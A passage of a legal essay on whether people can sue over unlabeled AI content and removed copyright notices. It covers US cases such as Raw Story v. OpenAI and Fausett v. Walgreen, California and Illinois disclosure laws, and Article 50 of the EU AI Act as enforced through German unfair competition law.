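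The Intercept also alleged how the bylines were removed. According to the text of the ruling on FindLaw, it said OpenAI used two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, to extract the main text from web pages. Dragnet cannot capture the author or title. Newspaper can, but The Intercept says OpenAI chose not to use that feature because it wanted the two sets of results to match. If that is true, the omission was deliberate, which helps to prove intent.

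Two more judges sided with Rakoff. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a suit by book authors in the Northern District of California, Judge Vince Chhabria treated the removal of the notices as interference with a property right and found that sufficient for standing. The Southern District of New York (2025) reached the same result that April for newspapers suing OpenAI, in an opinion by Judge Sidney Stein. He let the claims of the *Daily News* plaintiffs and the Center for Investigative Reporting proceed against OpenAI but dismissed, on other grounds, *The New York Times*'s claim over the removal of its notices. In December 2025, according to Sookman, he let the publisher Ziff Davis proceed with a claim over the removal of its notices in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*.

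The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had standing, but their section 1202 claim still failed. In June 2025 Chhabria ruled that Meta's copying of their books for training was fair use, which requires no permission, so there was no infringement for the missing notices to conceal. Any publisher that establishes standing may face the same argument.

McMahon refused to let Raw Story file a revised complaint, and the case then passed to Stein along with the other copyright suits against OpenAI. Raw Story asked him to reconsider, pointing out that every other set of plaintiffs in the combined litigation had survived a challenge to standing. Stein had upheld the newspapers' standing two months earlier, but in June 2025 he left McMahon's ruling in place and said the publishers could appeal (Moreno (2025), in *Judge Denies Raw Story, AlterNet's Bid To Revive OpenAI Suit*).

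### The appeals courts in 2026

The Ninth Circuit was the first appeals court to rule, in a case about computer code. Programmers had published code on GitHub under licenses that required anyone who copied it to include the author's name. They said that Copilot, an AI coding tool trained on that code, sometimes reproduced it nearly word for word without the name. In September 2026, the court held in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026) that the programmers had standing because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury.

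The programmers still lost because Section 1202 forbids removing or altering a notice, and the court held that Copilot creates new works that never contained one. Under this reasoning, leaving a notice out of a new work is not removing it. The programmers also argued that the companies removed notices when preparing the training data, but the court did not consider this argument because the programmers had forfeited it.

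Raw Story relied on that theory. On December 4, 2026, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, revived its suit by two votes to one. The publishers had argued that the text-extraction programs work by copying the article, and Raw Story (2026) reports that the court accepted this as unauthorized reproduction, a traditional form of copyright infringement. The trial court must now let them amend their complaint.

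Judge Richard Wesley, writing for the majority, left "for another day" the question of whether losing a byline is an injury in itself, according to Faisal's *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (2026). Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, reasoning that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if the bylines had stayed attached. His vote was somewhat surprising because he and Wesley had both asked OpenAI's lawyer highly skeptical questions at the argument in March, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces skeptical Second Circuit panel in Raw Story Media appeal* (2026).

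Jacobs's objection is strong, and the cardiologist would face the same causation problem if she sued only over the missing label. The best answer is that OpenAI's alleged copying of an article and removal of its byline were a single act, because the program produced a new copy without the byline. A publisher that challenges the removal is therefore challenging the copy too. This argument helps someone who owns the copyright in an article, but not a reader who owns no copyright and complains only that he does not know who wrote the text.

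Section 1202 would also do little against unlabeled deepfakes. If the supplement company stripped a machine-readable mark from the cardiologist's clip, it would be liable only if doing so helped to infringe someone's copyright or hide the infringement. American law gives no copyright to machine-made images with no human author, and the doctor has no copyright in her own face. A photographer whose credited portrait of her was used in the fake might have a claim.

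The MillerKing and Raw Story suits failed for different reasons. Lost clients are an ordinary injury, but MillerKing had no facts showing it had lost any. The publishers described in detail what happened to their articles but struggled to connect it to an injury that courts recognize. A plaintiff suing over unlabeled AI content could easily have both problems.

### What AI tracks take from a musician

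Musicians are a good test because streaming services divide a common pot of money, so their losses can be calculated. The French service Deezer (2026) reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that fully AI-generated tracks made up only 1–3% of its streams, although it was receiving nearly 90,000 such tracks a day. It also found that up to 85% of these tracks' streams in 2025 were fraudulent, typically plays by bots to collect royalties.

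Suppose a service pays musicians €4 million a month, divided equally among all streams. Listeners play human music 980 million times a month, so each stream earns about 0.41 cents, and an artist with 245,000 streams gets €1,000. Now AI tracks add 20 million streams, 2% of the new total of one billion, while the number of subscribers stays the same. Each stream now earns 0.4 cents, so the artist gets €980 a month, €20 less than before.

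She loses much less if the service detects the fraudulent streams and refuses to pay for them, as Deezer does. At the 85% rate, only 3 million of the 20 million AI streams would still count.

| AI share of all streams | Artist's monthly loss if every stream is paid | Loss if the service excludes 85% of AI streams |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €10.00 | €1.51 |
| 2% | €20.00 | €3.05 |
| 3% | €30.00 | €4.62 |

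These figures are averages, and Deezer's actual formula gives extra weight to artists with a regular audience. Some musicians will lose far more. A pianist who records sleep music competes with AI tracks that listeners may find just as soothing. If a fifth of her plays went to those tracks, she would lose €200 a month.

A visible label would recover only part of this loss. It wouldn't stop fraudulent streams by bots, though a machine-readable mark could help the service find them. Some real listeners would skip a track labeled as AI. If a third of them did, the artist in the example would get back about €1 of her €3.05. Deezer already labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so its figures may already include part of that benefit.

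Holding one defendant responsible would be harder still. If an uploader's unlabeled tracks drew 200,000 genuine streams a month, or 1% of the AI total, he would collect €800 a month at 0.4 cents per stream. About 20 cents of that would otherwise have gone to this artist. If an AI label would have turned away a third of his listeners, the missing label cost her about 7 cents a month.

Seven cents might still be enough for standing in an American court, because the Supreme Court said in *Czyzewski v. Jevic* (2017) that losing even a small amount of money is ordinarily an injury. The musician also has an advantage that MillerKing lacked, because DoNotPay's subscribers might never have hired a lawyer, whereas every payment to an AI track from a fixed royalty pool leaves less for everyone else. Her difficulty is *Lexmark*, which requires her to show that the uploader deceived listeners and that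 the deception drew them away.

A competing musician has an easier claim if the uploader invented a human band, because a false biography is a statement the musician can challenge. A missing label alone usually isn't enough. In 2025 a group called the Velvet Sundown, presented with band photographs and a biography, attracted more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify before its page acknowledged that the music was made with AI. The musician would still need evidence that people listened because they believed the band was real and not because they liked the songs.

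In the example where every stream is paid, musicians together lose €80,000 a month to AI tracks, so thousands of them could pool their claims. But their suit would need a defendant responsible for a large part of that sum, and the tracks come from many uploaders using several generators. In the OpenAI copyright litigation, the law professor Matthew Sag (2026) similarly argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that individual rights are a poor fit for "market dilution," the theory that a flood of AI works reduces demand for human ones. Judge Chhabria took that theory more seriously in *Kadrey*, but the plaintiffs offered hardly any evidence of it, and he ruled for Meta.

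Losses become traceable when one person takes a large enough amount. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, with using bots to stream hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. Labeling the songs would not have reduced the streams, because bots were playing them.

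## California's 2026 disclosure laws and the rules of state courts

Federal prosecutors could charge Michael Smith without identifying any musician he had hurt. Under most AI labeling laws, a public lawyer similarly brings the case and doesn't have to prove that anyone was personally injured. California's AI Transparency Act follows this model, and private plaintiffs can use it only indirectly. But the state's companion chatbot law lets injured users sue directly over a missing AI notice. Either law's usefulness to a plaintiff also depends on where they sue, since some state courts accept plaintiffs whom federal courts turn away.

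### A label that the user could decline

The California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), or SB 942, originally covered makers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. Each maker had to put a machine-readable mark in the content, provide a free tool for detecting its own output, and let the user add a visible label. The user was the person making the content, and people who want to deceive viewers are the least likely to add a label. The freelancer who produced the fake cardiologist could therefore decline it, and 300,000 people would watch a clip with no visible label even though the generator's maker had obeyed the law.

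The duty to offer a visible label lasted 59 days, from August 2, 2026, until SB 1000 removed it and the million-user threshold on September 30. At $5,000 for each day of violation, a company that had never offered the option would have accrued $295,000 in penalties. But according to the text published by CalMatters, SB 1000 ended any pending public suit over conduct that was no longer illegal.

Viewers may get a notice from platforms instead. Starting January 1, 2027, AB 853, a 2025 amendment, requires platforms with more than two million monthly users to check content for standard data about its origin. They must tell users clearly whether the data is there and which AI system made the content, and they may not knowingly strip that data out. This could put a notice beside the cardiologist's clip if the data survives. If the freelancer uploaded a screen recording of the clip, the platform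 might find no data to report.

*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also lists a new ban on deleting digital watermarks, which helps only when someone can find out who deleted one.

The act may be most useful to a private plaintiff as a source of evidence. The mark must record the maker's name, the version of the system, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The cardiologist could upload the clip to the maker's free tool and get evidence within minutes that it was synthetic. She might have to try several tools, because the act requires each one to recognize only its own maker's output. The tool generally must not reveal personal information, so it would not name the freelancer. If the maker keeps records linking the identifier to an account, she could ask a court to order the maker to hand over those records.

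### A chatbot user's right to sue

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship with a user. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, its operator must clearly disclose that it is not. The law excludes customer-service bots and most voice assistants.

| | AI Transparency Act, as amended | SB 243 |
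|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2, 2026, amended September 30, 2026 | January 1, 2026 |
| Who owes the disclosure | Makers of generators open to the public in California | Operators of companion chatbots |
| What they owe | Machine-readable mark and free checking tool | Notice that the chatbot is not human, if people would be misled |
| Who can sue | Attorney general, city attorneys, county counsel | Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation |
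| Money | Civil penalty of $5,000 per violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

Suppose a widower talks every night for two months to a chatbot that calls itself Clara. He pays $20 a month for the service. The operator never tells him that Clara is a chatbot, and he believes she is a woman in Oregon. He has lost $40 and can sue for $1,000 plus his legal fees. His neighbor uses the same service but knows from the first evening that Clara is a machine. The operator may have broken the law in her case too, because the test is what a reasonable person would believe, but she has no evident injury.

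A third user, who had a free account, believed Clara was human and felt humiliated when he learned the truth. His distress might be enough under SB 243, which, unlike the Unfair Competition Law, does not require lost money. But the statute's phrase "injury in fact" comes from federal standing law, and the California Supreme Court gave it its federal meaning in *Kwikset*. An operator could therefore cite *TransUnion* in a California court, even though Article III does not apply there.

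The law also leaves unclear what counts as one violation. If each of the widower's 60 conversations counted separately, he could claim $60,000 instead of $1,000. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the private right of action has drawn attention because the damages could be large.

According to CalMatters (2026), SB 1119, passed in September 2026, removes SB 243's special duties toward users whom the operator knows to be minors. From July 2027 it instead requires risk assessments and independent child-safety audits. A child can sue over a violation only after suffering "an actual harm."

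Governor Gavin Newsom has rejected broader rights for private people to sue. In 2025 he vetoed SB 11, which would have required makers of AI that can imitate people to warn users about legal liability and let people depicted in deepfakes sue. He doubted whether a warning would "dissuade wrongdoers" (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025, *California Tech Legislation Roundup*). On the day he approved SB 243, he vetoed a stricter children's chatbot bill that also would have let private people sue.

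### Borrowing a public law for a private suit

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The word "unlawful" allows a plaintiff to sue over a violation of almost any other law, even one that does not itself give her a right to sue. She must prove that a business broke the other law and that she lost money or property as a result.

In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private group sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors, even though the ban was a criminal statute. Voters had not yet added the lost-money requirement, so the group would lose today. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), customers based a state-law claim on violations of a federal law that requires banks to disclose account terms. Congress had repealed the private right of action under the federal law, but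 the court allowed the suit.

A legislature can prevent borrowing, but under *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), another statute must actually bar the suit or clearly permit the conduct. Leaving enforcement to public lawyers does neither by itself. California's consumer privacy act bars such suits by stating that nothing in it can serve as the basis for a private suit under another law. Courts have also found an implied bar in insurance. After the California Supreme Court ruled that private people could not sue insurers under the state's unfair insurance practices act, courts stopped them from bringing the same claim under the Unfair Competition Law.

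Unlike the privacy act, the AI Transparency Act has no clause that forbids borrowing. It creates no private right of action, as Morgan Lewis notes, but that does not settle whether a plaintiff can borrow it. A company would argue that the legislature deliberately chose public enforcement and even specified which lawyers may collect the penalty. The plaintiff would answer that she wants her own money back, not the penalty, and that the same legislature forbade borrowing in the privacy act. Her argument looks stronger under *Rose*, but it is untested because the act is so new.

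Recovering the lost money is the bigger obstacle. Suppose that in 2027 the buyer of the heart capsules sees the cardiologist's clip on a large platform and pays $79. The generator's maker illegally left out the mark, so the platform had nothing to display. She can plausibly argue that the missing mark caused her loss. But restitution is her only monetary remedy under this law, and she can't get it from the generator's maker, which never received her $79. The supplement company received the money but had no duty under the act. She might win an injunction ordering the maker to add marks in future if she could show she was likely to be deceived again.

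An advertising agency might have a stronger claim. Suppose it pays $200 a month for a generator because its clients insist on properly marked videos, then discovers that the marks are missing. The agency has lost money, which went to the generator's maker. A suit like this could improve compliance, but the people who watched the videos would get nothing from it.

### Illinois and the wording of a right to sue

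A federal judge must check a plaintiff's standing even if nobody raises it, but in Illinois state courts the defendant has to raise it as a defense. Two Illinois decisions reached opposite results for uninjured plaintiffs because the legislatures had worded the statutes differently.

In 2014 the amusement park company Six Flags scanned the thumb of Stacy Rosenbach's 14-year-old son for a season pass. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, and she said that neither she nor her son had given it. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corporation* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that he could sue without any injury beyond the violation of his rights. Akin Gump's *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) puts the possible damages at up to $5,000 per violation.

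Calley Fausett had a similar complaint about a smaller error. In March 2019, she paid a Walgreens in Phoenix to load money onto her prepaid debit card, and her receipts showed the first six and last four digits of the card number. Federal law allows no more than the last five. The first six mainly identify the bank and the type of card, and apparently nobody disputed that she was unharmed.

Two lower courts, relying partly on *Rosenbach*, let Fausett's case proceed for a class of at least 1,596,850 people. The federal act sets damages at $100 to $1,000 per person, so Walgreens faced about $160 million to $1.6 billion. In *Fausett v. Walgreen Co.* (2025), the Illinois Supreme Court reversed without dissent because Fausett had no standing.

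According to JD Supra, the court distinguished the two statutes by whether they specify who can sue. The fingerprint law gives a right of action to "any person aggrieved by a violation," while the federal law merely makes a willful violator liable to the consumer. Because the court found that the federal law did not specify who could sue, it applied the state's common-law rule, which requires a concrete injury. The distinction is rather thin, because a law that makes a company liable to a consumer leaves little doubt that the consumer can sue.

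This difference in wording matters for anyone drafting a labeling law. If Illinois provided that "any recipient of an unlabeled deepfake may sue for $1,000," the retired teacher who saw through the cardiologist's clip could rely on *Rosenbach*. If the statute instead made violators "liable to each recipient for $1,000," he would probably lose under *Fausett*. Even the first wording may not be safe, because the *Fausett* court left open whether plaintiffs need a concrete injury under that kind of statute too, according to Michael Scodro, a lawyer quoted by Mayer Brown. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) expects defendants to use *Fausett* against claims under several other federal consumer laws, including the one on debt collection.

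Walgreens also argued that Congress cannot let uninjured people sue under federal law, even in state court. The *TransUnion* majority had relied partly on the president's power to decide which violations to pursue, and Walgreens said that power is the same whichever court hears the case. The Illinois appeals court rejected the argument, reading *TransUnion* as a ruling about federal courts only. If the argument ever succeeded, the teacher could not sue under a federal labeling law in any court. State labeling laws would be unaffected because the president does not enforce them.

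### California and Washington

California's appeals courts also disagree about whether plaintiffs can sue without a concrete injury. In *Limon v. Circle K Stores* (2022), a job applicant sued a convenience-store chain over a badly drafted background-check form. A federal court dismissed his suit for lack of a concrete injury, and a California appeals court later rejected his state suit for much the same reason. But in *Chai v. Velocity Investments* (2025), another California appeals court allowed a suit over a debt-collection letter that printed a required notice in type that was too small. It held that the legislature had meant to let consumers collect statutory damages without proving a further injury. If California ever let viewers sue over an AI label that was too small to read, *Chai* would be their best precedent.

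Washington State's commercial email law is the closest American model for paying everyone who receives a deceptive message. It forbids false or misleading information in the subject line. In *Brown v. Old Navy* (2025), customers complained that the clothing chain's subject lines falsely presented sales as about to end. Old Navy argued that the law covered only subject lines that hid the fact that an email was an advertisement. The state's Supreme Court held, five to four, that the law covers any false or misleading subject line.

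The recipients did not have to show that they had believed the subject line or bought anything. At the time, the statute set damages at $500 per email. In *Wright v. Lyft* (2017), a case about unwanted text messages under the same statute, the court had held that these fixed damages establish both injury and causation.

If the supplement company emailed the cardiologist's clip to 2,000 people in Washington under the subject line "A message from your cardiologist," it would owe each of them $500, or $1 million in total, even if some were not fooled. The statute would not help people who saw the clip only in a social media feed. This right to sue is nearly as broad as the one California gave recipients of election deepfakes in AB 2839, but it applies to advertising, where legislators have more room to regulate speech.

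The aftermath of *Brown* also supports critics of such laws. Retailers soon faced dozens of similar class actions in Washington over phrases like "ends tonight." A shopper who got an extra day of a sale was misled, but it's hard to see how that caused $500 in harm.

### Moving a case to federal court and back

A company sued in state court can move the case to federal court when the claim arises under a federal law. It can also move many class actions under state law if the class has at least 100 members, more than $5 million is at stake, and at least one member comes from a different state than a defendant. The 2,000 email recipients, with $1 million at stake, would stay in state court, but a class of 300,000 claiming $1,000 each would qualify for federal court.

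The company may then want to argue that nobody in the class has a concrete injury. But if that means the federal judge lacks the power to hear the case, federal law requires the judge to send it back to state court rather than dismiss it.

*Collier v. SP Plus* (2018) shows how the tactic can fail. Drivers sued a parking company in an Illinois state court because their receipts from an airport lot in Dayton, Ohio, included their cards' expiration dates. The company moved the suit to federal court, then asked the judge to dismiss it because the drivers had not been harmed. The judge agreed, but the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ordered the case returned to state court. Because the company had moved the case, it had to show that the federal court could hear it, which meant showing that the drivers had been injured.

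After a company moves a suit from state to federal court, the two sides can end up arguing against their usual positions. The company has to maintain that a missing label injured people, while the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that it did not, so that the case will return to a friendlier state court. The Ninth Circuit held in *Polo v. Innovations International* (2016) that a federal judge who finds no injury must return the case even if the state court seems certain to dismiss it. Since *Fausett*, the drivers in *Collier* would probably lose in Illinois state court too.

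A federal court may also return a case to state court because the plaintiff seeks restitution under the Unfair Competition Law. Federal courts generally refuse to order restitution when ordinary damages would compensate the plaintiff. In *Ruiz v. Bradford Exchange* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that a judge may return a case to state court for this reason, but that the company can keep it in federal court by giving up the objection that damages would be enough, so a buyer who prefers a California court cannot be sure of staying in one.

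### Who should enforce these laws

The main argument for private suits is that public lawyers can't pursue every violation. Attorneys general have limited staff and many other duties, and AI cases are new to them. The first state suit over an AI chatbot was Kentucky's case this year against Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). California's attorney general had announced only about half a dozen settlements under the state's consumer privacy act by the end of 2025, nearly six years after it took effect.

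Fingerprint and face-recognition laws allow a rough comparison of private and state enforcement, because Illinois lets individuals sue while Texas leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Since Illinois passed its law in 2008, private plaintiffs have filed well over a thousand suits, one of which Facebook agreed to settle for $650 million. Texas has had its law since 2009 but did not sue under it until 2022, when it sued Facebook's parent company, Meta. Two years later, Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion.

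Private plaintiffs acted much sooner, but the single public case brought in more than twice as much as the Facebook settlement. The Illinois money went mostly to users, about $400 to each person who filed a claim, while Texas's settlement went to the state. Private suits also changed what companies sold. Sony decided not to offer Aibo, its robot dog that recognizes faces, in Illinois.

The argument against private suits is that damages can grow out of proportion to the harm. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company violates the fingerprint law every time it scans a worker's finger without proper consent. White Castle, a hamburger chain with about 9,500 affected workers, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The legislature amended the law in 2024 so that each person can recover only once for repeated scans. California could amend SB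 243 in the same way before a court has to decide whether Clara's operator broke the law once or 60 times.

After the rule on card receipts took effect, consumers filed hundreds of suits over receipts that showed an expiration date. Congress found in 2008 that none of the suits alleged harm to anyone's identity, and it shielded businesses from claims over past receipts of that kind. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Fausett v. Walgreen Co* similarly warns that Chamber members could face "ruinous litigation." Walgreens told the court that a ruling for Fausett would make Illinois a "magnet" for uninjured plaintiffs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Walgreens to Fight Class Certification in Reload Receipt Lawsuit*.

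The Illinois Supreme Court reasoned in *Rosenbach* that a law can't prevent a loss if people must suffer it before they can sue. This argument is persuasive for fingerprints, which nobody can replace after a theft, and somewhat persuasive for deepfakes, since a clip can reach 300,000 people before a government lawyer hears of it. It is weak for a label that was present but slightly too small. A legislature could deal with much of the problem by giving companies time to correct errors in a label's format and by reserving fixed damages for viewers who believed an unlabeled fake. The second limit would make class actions harder, though, because viewers' beliefs differ.

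California's Private Attorneys General Act lets workers sue their employers on the state's behalf over labor violations. Since 2024 the workers have received 35% of the penalties and the state has received the rest. If legislators extended this arrangement to the AI Transparency Act, a viewer who discovered an AI generator that did not mark its output could sue for $5,000 a day and keep $1,750 of it. The viewer's own lack of injury would matter much less because the claim would belong to the state. The US Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000), which allowed a private person to sue in federal court over the government's losses in return for a share of the money. However, employers have complained for years about technical claims under the California act, and the 2024 changes were partly a response to those complaints.

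### Other states and a possible federal override

Other states have mostly left enforcement to public officials. Utah requires some businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI, and its consumer protection agency can fine them up to $2,500 per violation. New York requires companion chatbots to remind users that the chatbot is not human, and its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Maine's 2025 law on chatbots that could be mistaken for people treats a violation as an unfair trade practice, which may allow customers to sue if they lost money on a purchase.

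California's earlier bot law, SB 1001, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. According to the National Law Review, SB 1001 relies on state enforcement, while SB 243 includes a private right of action.

The federal government could override some of these laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules.

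An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself. The administration needs a court ruling, a new act of Congress, or a valid rule from an agency that Congress has authorized to make it, and it is doubtful that the FCC has that authority over AI models. The order also called for a federal law that would leave state child safety rules in place. That exception would probably protect SB 1119 more than it would protect the AI Transparency Act.

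The House's moratorium would have left generally applicable laws in place. If Congress revived that version, the buyer could still sue the supplement company for fraud, and the cardiologist could still sue over the use of her face. But a plaintiff probably could not base an Unfair Competition Law claim on a violation of the AI Transparency Act.

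## Germany and Article 50 of the EU AI Act: injunctions without proof of personal harm

MillerKing lost its suit against DoNotPay because it could not identify a lost client, which a German competitor would not have needed to do. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to disclose deepfakes, and German law probably lets competitors and registered associations sue a company that doesn't. They can get an injunction against future violations without showing that they lost anything, but people who merely saw the unlabeled content cannot.

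### Who owes what under Article 50

The AI Act applies directly in every EU country. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, sets separate duties for "providers," who develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, and "deployers," who use one in their work.

| Duty | Who owes it | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot | Provider | It is obvious to a reasonably attentive person |
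| Put a machine-readable mark in generated audio, images, video and text | Provider | The system only helps with standard editing |
| Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data | Deployer | Some lawful police uses |
| Disclose that a deepfake is artificial | Deployer | Art, satire and fiction need only a notice that doesn't spoil the work |
| Disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | A person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

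People must receive this information clearly, and at the latest when they first encounter the system or the content.

Article 50 would require two disclosures for the cardiologist's clip. The maker of the video generator must add a machine-readable mark, and whoever deployed the generator must give viewers a notice. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a deployer can't rely on the machine-readable mark, because viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools. As amended, California's AI Transparency Act requires only the mark.

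The supplement company counts as the deployer if the freelancer worked on its behalf and under its control, but a freelancer who works independently is a deployer himself. The Act does not cover a private person who makes deepfakes as a pastime and posts them on social media, so it would not have applied to the schoolboys in Pennsylvania who made explicit images of their classmates.

Under the Act, a deepfake must resemble "existing" persons, objects or events. In its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (July 2026), which do not bind courts, the European Commission interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist. Under this interpretation, a deepfake of an invented doctor needs a label just as one of a real doctor does, whereas the New York and California laws on synthetic performers cover only the invented doctor.

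Under the transitional rules reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, providers whose generators were on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026, to add machine-readable marks. Deployers got no extra time to label deepfakes.

National authorities impose most of the fines. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* gives the maximum as the higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies. If the supplement company has 150 employees and sells €20 million worth of capsules a year, it could owe at most €600,000, while a group with a turnover of €1 billion could owe up to €30 million.

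### A right to complain

Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant does not have to be a victim, so someone who recognized a clip as AI-generated and was not deceived could still complain. The authority must take the complaint into account in its monitoring, but the Act doesn't oblige it to fine anyone, and the complainant gets no money if it does.

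The Act gives people no right to claim damages. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025. The Act leaves other remedies in place, and according to its preamble (European Commission, *Recital 170*), EU and national law already provide effective ones. Whether anyone can sue over a missing label therefore depends mostly on national law.

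### How a missing label becomes unfair competition

Section 3a of Germany's *Act against Unfair Competition* (2010) lets plaintiffs borrow other laws, much as California's Unfair Competition Law does, but a plaintiff who wants an injunction does not have to have lost money. A business acts unfairly under section 3a if two conditions are met:

- It breaks a legal rule that is at least partly meant to regulate market conduct in the interest of market participants, who include consumers and competitors.
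- The breach is capable of appreciably harming their interests.

Lawyers call a rule that meets the first condition a market-conduct rule. The duty to display full prices is an example, because it governs how a shop deals with customers. Tax laws generally don't qualify. A company that evades taxes can undercut its rivals, but German courts don't regard tax rules as protecting those rivals.

*Who Must Label and What Risks Are at Stake* (2026), by the German law firm Heuking, argues that Article 50 is a market-conduct rule. The labels protect consumers from being deceived about where content came from. They also protect companies that comply, since a rival's unlabeled advertisement may be more convincing. Section 3a only requires that the rule *also* regulate the market, and a duty to disclose a fake doctor in an advertisement seems to do so, even if Article 50 is mainly about public trust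 in information and applies equally to deployers who sell nothing.

The company has more room to dispute the second condition, appreciable harm. A fake medical endorsement plainly meets it, but an AI-generated beach behind a real model in a swimwear advertisement might not.

German unfair competition law is also limited to commercial practices, meaning conduct connected with selling or buying goods or services. Steve Kramer's fake Biden call told people not to vote and promoted no product. If a consultant placed such a call in Germany, he would probably have to label it because he used AI professionally, but competitors could not use section 3a against him.

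### From the warning letter to the injunction

Four kinds of plaintiffs can ask for an injunction: competitors that do a real amount of business, registered business associations, registered consumer organizations, and bodies such as chambers of commerce. Ordinary consumers can't, and neither can the hospital, because it doesn't compete with the supplement company. The cardiologist would have to rely on her rights in her face and voice.

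Suppose a rival capsule maker in Cologne finds the unlabeled clip. Its lawyer saves a recording and sends the supplement company a warning letter (*Abmahnung*). In the letter, the lawyer identifies the clip, explains the breach and asks the company to sign a promise by a deadline, often about a week away. The company would promise never to advertise with unlabeled deepfakes again, and to pay the rival a penalty, say €5,000, each time it does.

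The dispute ends if the company signs a promise, backed by a penalty, not to break the rule again. Deleting the clip or adding a label is not enough, because German courts presume that a business that has broken a rule once will do so again, and normally only such a promise removes that presumption.

If the company refuses, the rival can ask for an interim injunction, which a court may grant within days. The rival has to move quickly, because many courts will not treat a case as urgent if the plaintiff has known of the breach for more than about a month. The alternative is an ordinary lawsuit, which can take a year or longer. A court can fine a company that disobeys an injunction up to €250,000 for each violation, and the money goes to the state.

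A rival seeking an injunction does not have to produce order figures or a customer who changed her mind. It needs such evidence only if it also seeks damages, and then it has the same trouble as an American competitor in showing which sales it lost and why. The injunction is available without this proof because Germany's Act against Unfair Competition also protects the public's interest in undistorted competition. Legislators chose rivals and associations to defend that interest, whether or not they can show injury.

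### What the Wettbewerbszentrale would label

The Wettbewerbszentrale is the largest of the business associations, and its members include more than 1,000 companies and over 700 trade associations and chambers. It regularly sends warning letters and sues, so its opinion on Article 50 matters to advertisers. It published guidance in February 2026 and a second version on July 29. The second version, *Kennzeichnung KI-generierter Inhalte* ("labeling AI-generated content"), does not commit the association to pursuing or sparing any particular kind of case.

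The guidance works through several AI-generated pictures:

- A realistic woman on a beach, in an advertisement for swimwear, should have a label to be safe. She resembles no particular person, but viewers could take the picture for a photograph.
- A cartoon of a woman on a beach does not need one.
- Neither does a clock tower resembling Big Ben in a giant hooded sweater, since nobody would believe that a clothing company had dressed the real tower.
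- A bombed city center, in an advertisement for a nonfiction book about war, should have a label, even if it shows no identifiable street.
- An oil portrait could need one if the advertiser sells hand-painted portraits, because customers might think that it is a real painting.

An image that fools readers of a health magazine may not fool gamers, and people are more easily fooled by a picture that appears for a few seconds or in low resolution. The association advises using "KI," the German abbreviation, for German audiences who might not understand "AI." Appeals courts have already criticized influencers who disclosed advertising to Germans with English tags such as "#ad."

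The most important passage for defendants is a suggestion that courts may require a label only when its absence could decisively influence how the audience behaves. The wording of Article 50 contains no such limit. If courts adopted it, they would probably require a label on the eczema cream advertisement with an invented customer, but not on the orange juice advertisement with a synthetic woman smiling over her glass. American buyers face a similar test when they have to prove that an omission was material in order to get their money back. In Germany, the test would determine whether the company had to use a label at all.

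The threshold would spare small businesses many pointless disputes. It would also make the duty harder to follow, because advertisers would have to guess which images influence people. Viewers could no longer assume that an unlabeled picture is real. Since section 3a already excludes trivial breaches from private suits, there is less reason to narrow Article 50 as well.

No German court appears to have ruled yet on a missing AI label under Article 50, which is only four months old. The rulings that the Wettbewerbszentrale lists are about the content of AI output, such as copied song lyrics or false statements. An appeals court in Hamm held a cosmetic surgery business liable after its chatbot invented specialist titles for its doctors, and a Hamburg court held X liable for a false statement by Grok. A label would not have prevented either problem, because people can know that a statement comes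 from AI and still believe it.

### Ten seconds of gray text on YouTube

The nearest precedent is a ruling about labels for paid advertising. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users declare that their content is commercial, and then to ensure that other users can recognize this clearly and "in real time." When a creator makes that declaration, YouTube shows "Enthält bezahlte Werbung" ("contains paid advertising") in a corner of the video for the first ten seconds.

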